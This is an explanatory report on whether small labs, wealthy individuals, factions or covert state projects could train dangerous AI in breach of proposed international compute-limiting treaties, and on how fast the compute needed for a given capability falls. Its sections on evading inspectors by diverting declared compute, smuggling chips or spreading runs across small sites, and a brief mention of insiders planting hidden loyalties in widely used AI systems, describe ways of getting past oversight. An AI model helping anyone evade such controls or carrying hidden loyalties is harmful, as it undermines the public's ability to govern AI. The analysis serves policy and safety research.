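# Rogue AI development by small actors after a global settlement

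## What a settlement would restrict, and who might break it

Rogue AI development is the training of a dangerous AI system in breach of rules that most of the world follows. Those rules would come from a settlement, meaning a lasting agreement, led by the major powers, that limits or supervises the development of advanced AI. No such settlement exists, but researchers have drafted detailed ones since 2025, mainly because they fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They worry most about states, especially whether the United States and China would sign, how each could check on the other, and what to do about a country that stays out. They pay less attention to small actors, which are labs, wealthy individuals or factions with far fewer resources than a major state or a leading AI company. Whether a small actor could train a dangerous system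 while the major powers kept to the settlement depends first on what the settlement restricts.

### Why the rules fall on chips

Making an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. The detailed proposals put their main controls on compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Chips are physical, so inspectors can count them and measure their speed, and whoever holds them can cut off everyone else's access by unplugging a cable. A large cluster is also hard to hide because it uses so much power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Few firms make the chips. As of 2024, Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended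 on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds.

Ideas have none of these properties. A published paper is easy to copy, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Developers also cannot do without compute, and their reliance on it is set to grow as AI systems gain wider abilities. This is the first argument for checking compute in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The brief describes two ways to use compute for control, governing where chips go and changing how they are designed.

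The proposals use the same few terms. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. By 2025, the largest training runs had used more than 10^26 FLOP. Chip capacity is measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), each of which performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second. Training creates a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs the finished model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, while training a leading model takes thousands. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which the rules ban a run or require supervision.

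A compute threshold like this is a proxy for capability, which is what the rule-makers care about, and it leaves computing below a certain level unregulated. Sastry and colleagues say compute rules would miss small, specialised models with dangerous abilities, as well as steady improvements in algorithms and hardware. To protect privacy, they also advise governments not to regulate small-scale computing at all. Small actors work at or below the threshold, and the two most detailed designs for a settlement treat computing at that scale very differently.

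### Two designs

The stricter one came out in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned against building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary on each article. The United States and China lead the coalition, and each holds a veto. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

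The ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the threshold by the middle of that year. Many of those models have freely downloadable parameters, which nobody can withdraw, so the draft also limits further training of models that predate the treaty to 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability directly, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

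Any cluster of more than 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth in 2025, must also sit in a declared facility under monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, work together on a job, or are connected by a link faster than 25 gigabits a second. A cap on total memory makes it harder to spread a run over many small sites. The limit of 16 follows from the compute thresholds. On optimistic assumptions, an unmonitored owner running 16 H100s at half their peak rate would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where supervision begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins.

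Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this limit would be hard for inspectors to enforce. They think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. They also see a risk that private citizens will assemble a forbidden cluster from loose chips. To prevent this, the draft requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales.

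The draft's most contentious part restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, techniques for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Without this restriction, the authors argue, the thresholds would become less effective over time, because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by about a factor of three each year. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft allows medical, scientific and industrial AI that does not advance general abilities. The authors intend the halt to last decades if necessary, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist.

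The second design lets AI advance. *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, presents the group's recommendations to governments as a year-by-year story. It is not meant as a forecast. The group is a small nonprofit that drew wide attention in 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario of disaster. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the core of the new plan as a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040, while the group would otherwise expect it in 2030.

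Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, gives the fullest short account of how the settlement would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace nearly all the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors inspect. From the early 2030s, companies train better models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best human experts and use those systems to help make superintelligence safe. For about six months in 2029, according to the project's *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the scenario is close to the MIRI design, with no compute-heavy AI research.

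Growth under Plan A is mostly in hardware. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that the world's compute will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the governments hold software back. Companies may still look for better algorithms, but they must publish what they find, and a consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use. As a safeguard, America puts its data centres in Mongolia and China puts its in Canada, where the rival's forces could easily reach them if the deal collapsed.

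Plan A also has a rough deadline, because it is meant to finish before academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous system. After that, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and an agreement could no longer work without trust. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one of several reasons for not simply stopping AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, report that its authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%.

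Under the MIRI treaty, a rogue lab would be short of chips, and its knowledge of methods would go out of date unless it did its own illegal research. Under Plan A, the latest methods would be public, and the lab would lack only the hardware. Forethought concludes that a defector who obtained the hardware could use every banned technique almost at once.

### Who might break it

The candidates are easiest to compare by cost. The totals below use the MIRI price of roughly $31,000 a chip, the same assumptions about speed, and a year of uninterrupted running. They cover chips but not buildings, power, networking or staff.

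| Who | Chips | Cost of chips | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone at the MIRI limit | 16 H100e | $500,000 | 5×10^23 |
| Small lab | 100 to 1,000 H100e | $3 million to $31 million | 3×10^24 to 3×10^25 |
| Wealthy individual | 10,000 H100e | $310 million | 3×10^26 |
| Faction using 1% of a site with 100,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | little or nothing | 3×10^25 |
| State's covert project | 660,000 H100e | $21 billion | 2×10^28 |

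A small lab's strength is its people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to the most advanced work, and that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A treaty that closed large parts of the industry would put some of those 5,000 out of work, and a small lab could hire them. With a few million dollars, such a lab could break the MIRI ban within months. But even the better-funded lab in the table would stay below the 10^26 FLOP of the largest runs of 2025, and it would need a better method to close the gap.

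In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter noted that the plan largely discounts the chance of a small lab finding a new approach that needs little compute. The commenter was inclined to agree, because about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale, but gave no source for that figure and called the question a crux. Another commenter wanted legal limits on publishing research because such an approach might be found.

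A wealthy individual could more easily afford the chips than hide them. About $310 million buys enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months, and many private fortunes could cover that. But the 10,000 H100s required would need about 13 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate a site of that size. The buyer would also have to get every chip out of a supply chain that the settlement monitors from the factory onward. A rich sponsor would do better to spend less and hire good researchers, which would make the project the same as a small lab's.

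A faction is a group inside a government, an army or an AI company that diverts declared compute to its own ends. It needs to buy almost nothing, because one per cent of a large site's compute, diverted for twelve days, is enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few insiders might gain exclusive access to powerful AI, or plant hidden loyalties in systems that everybody uses. Inspectors are the faction's main obstacle. The MIRI draft would have them measure power use and rerun declared jobs to check that the results match. They would also slow the connections between chips, because training as of 2025 needed much faster links than inference did. Plan A would subject a faction to similar scrutiny, but its sites would hold far more compute.

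A state's covert project, meaning AI development that a government hides from the settlement's inspectors, shows how large evasion could get with state funding, though a state is not a small actor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025 in breach of American export controls, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* puts a secret Chinese effort at a similar order of magnitude, 1.5 million H100e before allowing for detection. Both figures are far below the 27 million or so H100e that Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates for an open national programme spending around $230 billion a year.

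A smuggling state would have several hundred times as many chips as a well-funded private lab, and other advantages too. A government can set hardware aside before it signs, mislead inspectors, and use its own spies. A private lab has its own government searching for it, with sales records, reporting laws and police. Scher and colleagues accordingly name countries outside the agreement and secret state-backed efforts inside it as the two threats to their treaty. A small lab that a government quietly protects would fall between a private lab and a state project, because it would have only a lab's budget but the government would help it hide.

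### What a rogue project needs

Any of these actors would have to meet three conditions to endanger the rest of the world. It would need enough compute for its methods, enough time before somebody stopped it, and a resulting system that was dangerous despite whatever the defenders had by then.

A developer with fewer chips needs more time. Sixteen chips may escape notice, but they take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, not counting failed attempts, and each month gives a colleague another chance to reveal the project. A thousand chips do the same work in twelve days but are much harder to buy and house. A better algorithm reduces both the time and the number of chips needed, which is why the MIRI draft would restrict research.

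The condition about defenders depends heavily on the settlement. If the MIRI ban works, everyone else's AI stays near its level when the treaty took effect, so a rogue system that got well past that level would face defenders with weaker AI. Under Plan A, defenders would have very large numbers of expert-level systems by the mid-2030s, so a rogue of the same quality would be outnumbered. Scher and colleagues doubt that good equipment is enough. They suggest that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour the attacker however well the defender prepares, and that even where defence wins in the end, there may be a period when AI can attack critical computer systems that nobody has yet hardened.

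## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The MIRI draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. A month after the draft came out, its first author, Aaron Scher, published a new best guess of 20× a year in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). A small lab would wait about two years for a tenfold reduction in compute at the lower rate and nine months at the higher one.

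Both figures describe gains in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a training method gets from a given amount of compute. The name is a little misleading, because better training data also raises this efficiency.

### Catching up and pushing ahead

"Algorithmic progress" can refer to two quantities. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the gain that better methods give leading developers as they pursue capabilities that nobody has yet. Catch-up progress is fairly easy to measure, since it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on how well an old method would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave it. Researchers rarely test this at full scale, and instead train models with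 the old method at several smaller sizes and extrapolate.

Unlike the leader, a follower knows from the start that the capability can be achieved, may learn how the leader achieved it, and can train on text that the leader's model wrote. The frontier rate can still be higher than the follower's if extra compute yields smaller and smaller gains at the frontier, because a better method then saves an enormous amount of compute.

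The catch-up rate matters more for a small actor, which does not need to be first. Suppose a leading company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model that can help design a weapon. A lab limited to 10^24 FLOP can match it once methods have improved a hundredfold, which takes two years at 10× a year and a little over four at 3×. But the catch-up rate does not apply to capabilities that nobody has reached. A rogue lab that wanted to go well beyond the level the settlement allows would have no leader to learn from. That level would stay fixed under the MIRI ban and rise with the ceiling under Plan A.

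### Drawing the line

To measure catch-up progress, researchers pick a capability level, usually a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) or on an average of several. They list the models that reach it in order of release, and keep only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. Then they plot the compute of these record-setters against time, on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line:

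log₁₀ C(t) = a − s·t

Here C is the compute needed, t is the time in years, a is the starting level and s is the steepness of the fall. The compute needed shrinks by a factor of 10^s each year.

Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database of models and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. In these data, 31 models score 30 or more on the index, and five of them set a new record for low compute, the first in December 2024 and the last in September 2025. The line through those five has s = 1.22, so the compute needed for a score of 30 fell at a rate of about 17× a year (10^1.22 ≈ 17), or by half every three months.

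The example also shows the method's weakness. The slope is fitted to five points that span less than nine months, so even the yearly rate is an extrapolation. When Scher dropped each point in turn and refitted the line, the rate ranged from 14× to 26×.

The Chinese company Alibaba used about 8.6×10^24 FLOP to train Qwen2.5-72B. Seven and a half months later it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took 7.8×10^23 FLOP to train, an eleventh as much, and beat the older model on the tests Scher compared. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 47 in a year.

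### Estimates for training compute

The 3× figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which studied models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then use post-training to teach the model to follow instructions and, in recent models, to reason through a problem before answering. Because the figure leaves out gains from post-training, it is probably too low for current models.

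Scher's scores do reflect post-training. The median across capability levels is 16× a year. The mean, using Scher's own subjective weights, is 57×, which the title rounds to 60×. The estimates range from 2× at a score of 50, where the trend line rests on only two models, to about 30,000× at a score of 45. The line for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which was trained with a great deal of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less. As Scher concedes, the state of the art did not improve tenfold in that week; xAI had used more compute than it needed. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another very large run, lowers the weighted mean to 44× but leaves the median at 16×, so the median is the safer figure. Scher's overall estimate, 20× a year with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, also draws on the older and lower estimates.

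Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a more indirect route. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, and assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k·log F + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the method. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within one generation share the same recipe and differ mainly in size. That gave k = 0.168. They then found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. A better method lets a developer reach the same C with less F, and the saving is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

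The estimate of k is the weak point because it rests on twelve models and the Llama generations disagree. The Llama 2 models alone give 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20×. The paper's plausible range across all three generations is 1× to 50×. An appendix also applies the line-fitting method to ten overlapping bands of capability and gets a median of about 10×, with a spread from 2× to 400×. The paper calls that result quite unreliable and illustrates why with GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4 and trained with about a fifth of the compute for similar performance. Treating that one-month difference as a trend would give a rate of 5^12, or about 240 million×, a year.

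Scher disputes their preference because twelve models are less evidence than the larger set used for the fitted lines. The lines do use more data, but a few unusual models determine their slope. The statistical model reduces the influence of those models but depends on an assumption that can be tested on only about a dozen models.

Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 papers, reviewed the literature for Epoch AI in February 2026 and found that the published error bars ran from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho also acknowledged that one of his own papers wrongly treated all labs as having equally good software at any given time. Correcting this might slow the estimated growth as much as ninefold. Ho found some reassurance in a simple comparison. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That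 gain works out to between 2× and 5× a year over the years between the two models. Ho's best guess was 10× a year with post-training compute included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though he said the number might change from day to day.

### Why prices fall at a different rate

Several groups have measured how much the cost of getting a given score from a finished model has fallen. These figures are easier to find because sellers publish their prices but rarely their training compute. However, they cover inference, while a compute threshold counts training compute.

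The largest recent estimate is from Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13× a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest when a score has only just been reached, by 75× a year, and slows to 4.7× a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive.

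Part of such a fall does not come from better methods, and Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the parts in *The Price of Progress*. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they found that the cost of a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by 5× to 10× a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because competition among the many firms running them keeps prices close to cost. After also adjusting for the falling price of chips, they found that algorithmic efficiency in inference improved by about 3× a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models of the day rose by 3× to 18× a year because the models grew and reasoned at greater length.

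*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a much lower figure. Zhu built a price index of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers, covering the whole market for text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026. After adjusting for quality, the price per token (the word fragments that models read and write) fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but cautions that the data on this are too sparse to test Epoch AI's figure. The estimates differ mostly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu averages over everything on sale. A small actor would look for the cheapest route, so Roodman and Bye's approach is closer to its situation.

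| Source | What falls | Factor a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training compute, 2012–2023 | 3× | |
| MIRI | Training compute, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60×, with 20× as best guess | 2× to 200× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute | 6×, or 10× from fitted lines | 1× to 50×, or 2× to 400× |
| Epoch AI | Training compute, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
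| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given score, 2024–2025 | 5× to 10×, or 3× for algorithms alone | |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of a given score, since 2023 | 13× | 4.7× to 75×, by age of the level |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted price per token, 2025–2026 | 1.7× | 1.1× to 2.4× |

Prices can fall without a matching fall in training compute, for several reasons. Cheaper chips lower the price in dollars but not the number of FLOPs. A seller can cut its margin or sell at a loss. Most important for a rogue lab, a model that takes little compute to run may have taken a lot to develop, because the developer first trained a much larger model and used it to teach the small one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, but this does not mean that they could have been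 trained on one. Price data are therefore mainly a rough check. Scher reads them as weak evidence for a catch-up rate below 20× to 60×.

### What could inflate the high estimates

Every measurement above uses benchmarks. Developers know which benchmarks buyers look at and train their models on similar tasks, and later models have had more of this practice. The index that Scher used also gives much weight to agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Few developers trained for these in 2023, so older models look worse on the index than they did on the tests of their time. Some of the measured progress is therefore specific to the tests. Ho regards this as a reason for only slightly more caution, since models that do well on tests also tend to improve on other work. The doubt is larger for a settlement because dangerous abilities are a small and particular set, and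 a model that needs little compute but matches one that needs far more on school mathematics may not match it at planning an attack.

Test questions can also leak into the training data, so that a model has in effect seen the answers. Of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check for this, six behaved differently for newer models than for older ones, which is consistent with leaks. Leaving those six out hardly changed the models' ranking, but under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments it cut the measured gain in capability roughly in half. Under the third, which Zhu had chosen in advance, the effect was smaller and could have been zero. Zhu studied prices, so applying the correction to training compute is a guess. If it halved Scher's median on a logarithmic scale, 16× a year would become 4×.

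Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can greatly reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took 3% of BERT's training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Scher thinks it right to count such savings, because a follower can normally use whatever models exist. That is reasonable for a rogue lab that has a strong model to learn from, but for a lab without one the measured rate is too high, by an unclear amount. When Ho and colleagues put the models they knew to be distilled back into their data, the estimate changed only from 6× to 5× a year. This suggests that distillation is not the main cause of the fall in compute, but the comparison is rough because developers seldom disclose whether they used it.

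Developers have also moved compute from training to inference. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, and so gets a better score from the same training run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of progress to this. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In the Alibaba pair, the newer model took an eleventh of the compute to train, but it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with about 8.5 million for the older one. By Scher's estimate, the bill for the tests rose from $3.40 to $38.

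Scher does not think this matters much, because running costs are small next to the damage a capable model could do. In one experiment Scher cites, a working cyberattack cost about $24 in inference. That seems right for a rogue group that needs only a few successes. But a group that needed thousands of copies working for months would still need many chips to run them, even if training the model took few.

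Two problems with the data can make the compute needed for a given score look too low. First, most of the compute figures leave out post-training, while the scores include its benefits. Scher thinks post-training adds less than 10% to compute for the great majority of the models in the data, but for some, such as Grok 4, it adds a lot. Second, the method keeps only the lowest-compute models, so any figure that is too low by mistake tends to set the trend line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a fall of about 200× a year, which Scher traced to wrong entries for two models in the database.

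### What the headline figures count

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works mainly on the safety of future, brain-like AI, divides this progress into kinds that behave quite differently. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have improved compute efficiency by less than 10× in total since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and one correction to how developers balanced model size against data. The largest of these gains, perhaps 2× or 3×, came from a design in which only part of the network processes each token.

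Engineers keep tuning their software to the chips they have, which may cut the compute needed 20-fold compared with a careless first attempt. These savings are limited because a chip cannot run above full capacity. Better data, including work by paid experts and text from stronger models, also helps a great deal. Other advances, such as those that let models reason or handle longer documents, are hard to express as savings in compute.

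Byrnes also thinks that the best-known figures count some gains twice. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the run, so a developer who adopted it once and then only scaled up would appear, in the 2024 method, to improve its algorithms every year. If training is capped, it matters how much of the measured progress depends on scale in this way. Byrnes also questions a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that methods were improving by about 4× a year. A company might keep its chips 60% busy, buy more, drop to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate, and then work its way back to 60%. Its engineers may count the recovery as a 1.5× gain in efficiency, but an outsider who sees only the chips and their usual level of use has already counted it as more compute.

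As a test, Byrnes used nanochat, a small training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy puts the cost at $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2, a fall of 600× in seven years. Byrnes splits the 600× as follows:

- 6× from cheaper chips
- 5× from better learning algorithms
- 2.5× from tuning to the hardware
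- 8× from better data

The split is a guess that Byrnes admits he hasn't checked in detail, and he has never trained a large language model. The total is firmer. Excluding the gain from cheaper chips, it is a 100× reduction in seven years, or a little under 2× a year. This is a very old capability, and for most of those years nobody was trying hard to reproduce it cheaply. Still, the figure is a reason to be wary of assuming that a rate from one recent year will hold for many.

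### A range for small actors

The rate that applies to a small actor depends on what it can obtain. A lab with the published methods, good data and a strong model to learn from has nearly everything that produced the measured falls. For a capability first reached in the past year or two, a defensible range for that lab is 3× to 20× a year, most likely 5× to 10×. A rate as low as 3× would require that post-training and better data have added little since 2023, or that leaked tests and practice on the tests explain most of their apparent gains. Estimates above 20× rely on a few models, short time spans and subjective weights, and most of the known biases push them up.

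A lab without a strong model to learn from, or without good data, should expect a slower fall. Byrnes estimates about 1.3× a year for the core algorithms alone, and the rate for nanochat, which benefited from good public data, is just under 2×. For either kind of lab, the fall would probably slow as the capability ages, if training compute behaves at all like the prices that Roodman and Bye tracked.

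## Whether efficiency keeps improving when training is capped

The compute needed to match a recent capability has probably been falling by 5× to 10× a year. Researchers measured that fall while developers were making training runs about four times bigger each year. A settlement would stop or limit that growth, and nobody has seen how fast methods improve without it.

Compute and methods are linked in two ways. Some methods are scale-dependent improvements, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, so a small run gains little from them. Researchers also use compute to find and test better methods. If both links are strong, a cap on compute also slows the decline in how much compute a rogue lab needs, but if both are weak, that decline continues and the cap delays a rogue lab by only a few years.

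### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Researchers measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. A scale-independent method that halves the compute for a run of 10^15 FLOP also halves it for a run of 10^25. A scale-dependent method might halve the compute for the smaller run and cut it by a factor of 1,000 for the larger one.

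To find out which kind has mattered more, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older network design that it displaced after 2017. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer, and tuned the learning rate at each size. They then recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. For both designs, the loss above an unavoidable minimum fell as a power of the compute C. If the old design's loss falls as C^−p and the new one's as C^−q, the gain from switching is

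f(C) = K · C^(1 − p/q)

where K is a constant. When p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. The Transformer's loss fell more steeply than the LSTM's, so its gain grew with compute:

| Training compute | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | about 6× | measured |
| 10^17 FLOP | about 28× | measured |
| Level of 2017 | about 91× | extrapolated |
| 1.3×10^22 FLOP | about 725× | extrapolated |

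Over the measured range, the gain slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Byrnes thinks the 2024 estimate of 3× a year includes this growth as new progress.

The team identified one other large improvement of this kind. Until 2022, developers following the usual advice put too much of their extra compute into bigger models and too little into more training text. Correcting the balance barely reduces the compute needed at 10^20 FLOP but cuts it by up to about tenfold at the frontier.

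The other changes they tested gave small gains. They built a "retro" Transformer by returning four components to their 2017 versions. Tests of the components one at a time suggested that the modern versions would together give a 3.55× gain, but the actual combined gain was 1.33× and hardly changed with scale.

The whole set of changes, extrapolated to the frontier, made training about 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025. The two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the gain at only about 155× if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP throughout. Efficiency would then have improved 1.9× a year instead of 3.5×. Gundlach and colleagues mention a gain of only 20× at that scale, or about 1.5× a year over the same period.

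Most of the 155× comes from the switch to the Transformer, which would already be in general use when a settlement began. The scale-independent improvements the team counted come to about 2.6×, or roughly 12× including published estimates for better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens.

### How far the finding carries

The team's largest runs took about 10^17 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the threshold at which the MIRI draft would ban training. The bigger gains in the table therefore depend on the fitted lines staying straight far beyond the data. A revised version of the paper lowers the 2017 figure from 91× to 77×. The team also concedes that better tuning might narrow the gap, because few people have studied how to scale LSTMs.

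Other evidence suggests that they underestimated scale-dependence. They treated mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token, as a fixed 2× gain. Forethought cites two other studies, one that puts the gain at 7× for a run of 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20× for a run of 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with scale.

A University of Chicago team reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It surveyed successive versions of well-documented model families, then tested several improvements on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Three improvements that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5×. Another, which saves memory, gave no gain in training at that size but became valuable in larger models. Published estimates put the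 Transformer's gain at 10× to 50× at large scale, and Josephson guesses that improvements that depend on scale account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. However, the team tested only one model size and relied on published work to decide which methods depend on scale.

Scale-dependence could also affect Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6× a year. Their formula assumes that a better method adds the same amount of capability at every compute budget. If better methods instead make extra compute more useful, the added capability grows with the budget, and a small lab gains less than the average rate implies.

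The strongest evidence that efficiency would keep improving under a cap comes from GPT-2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pre-training loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer and the target loss stayed fixed, so neither the switch from the LSTM nor the growth of training runs can explain the fall.

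The recent catch-up measurements also reflect real savings. Alibaba matched its own older model with an eleventh of the compute. It is unclear whether developers would have found the methods behind such savings without a growing supply of chips for experiments.

All of the scale-dependence experiments measure pre-training. Much of the recent progress came from post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever worked. Forethought thinks these gains probably depend on scale too, because a model must solve some problems before there is any success to strengthen, and small models seem to stop improving much sooner than large ones. But Forethought says there is no conclusive evidence. An experiment would be hard to design, because post-training comes after many other steps and researchers have no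 agreed way to measure how well its benefits carry over to unfamiliar tasks. If post-training gains are scale-independent, a cap would slow progress much less than the pre-training results suggest.

### How much compute it takes to find a better method

A method that helps only at large scale is easy to miss in small experiments, and some methods may look worse there. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute would make better methods harder to discover as well as to use. The historical record only partly supports this inference.

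*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, estimated the total FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. Nine of the innovations took almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without a full training run. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, on the order of 10^21 FLOP, would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s.

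The Transformer is the largest known scale-dependent improvement. Its inventors used about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine, whose eight chips together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Their experiments would fit easily within the MIRI draft's unmonitored limits of 16 H100e and 10^22 FLOP.

These figures omit failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale. They also omit private research at companies such as OpenAI and Google. But researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments or stopped poor ones sooner, so a cap might have blocked fewer innovations than Barnett counts.

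Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5× a year and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1× a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take around 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level could slow research noticeably. The growth may mean that the easy discoveries are running out, or only that researchers use whatever compute they have.

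Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that finding efficiency gains requires frontier-scale experiments. Davidson thinks that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer and fewer experiments are frontier-sized. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains and far more than an independent researcher has.

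Both could be right about their own cases. A legitimate lab with a few hundred chips may see enough to extrapolate, but a rogue lab that keeps to 16 chips to avoid notice probably cannot, unless it gets ideas from people with more chips.

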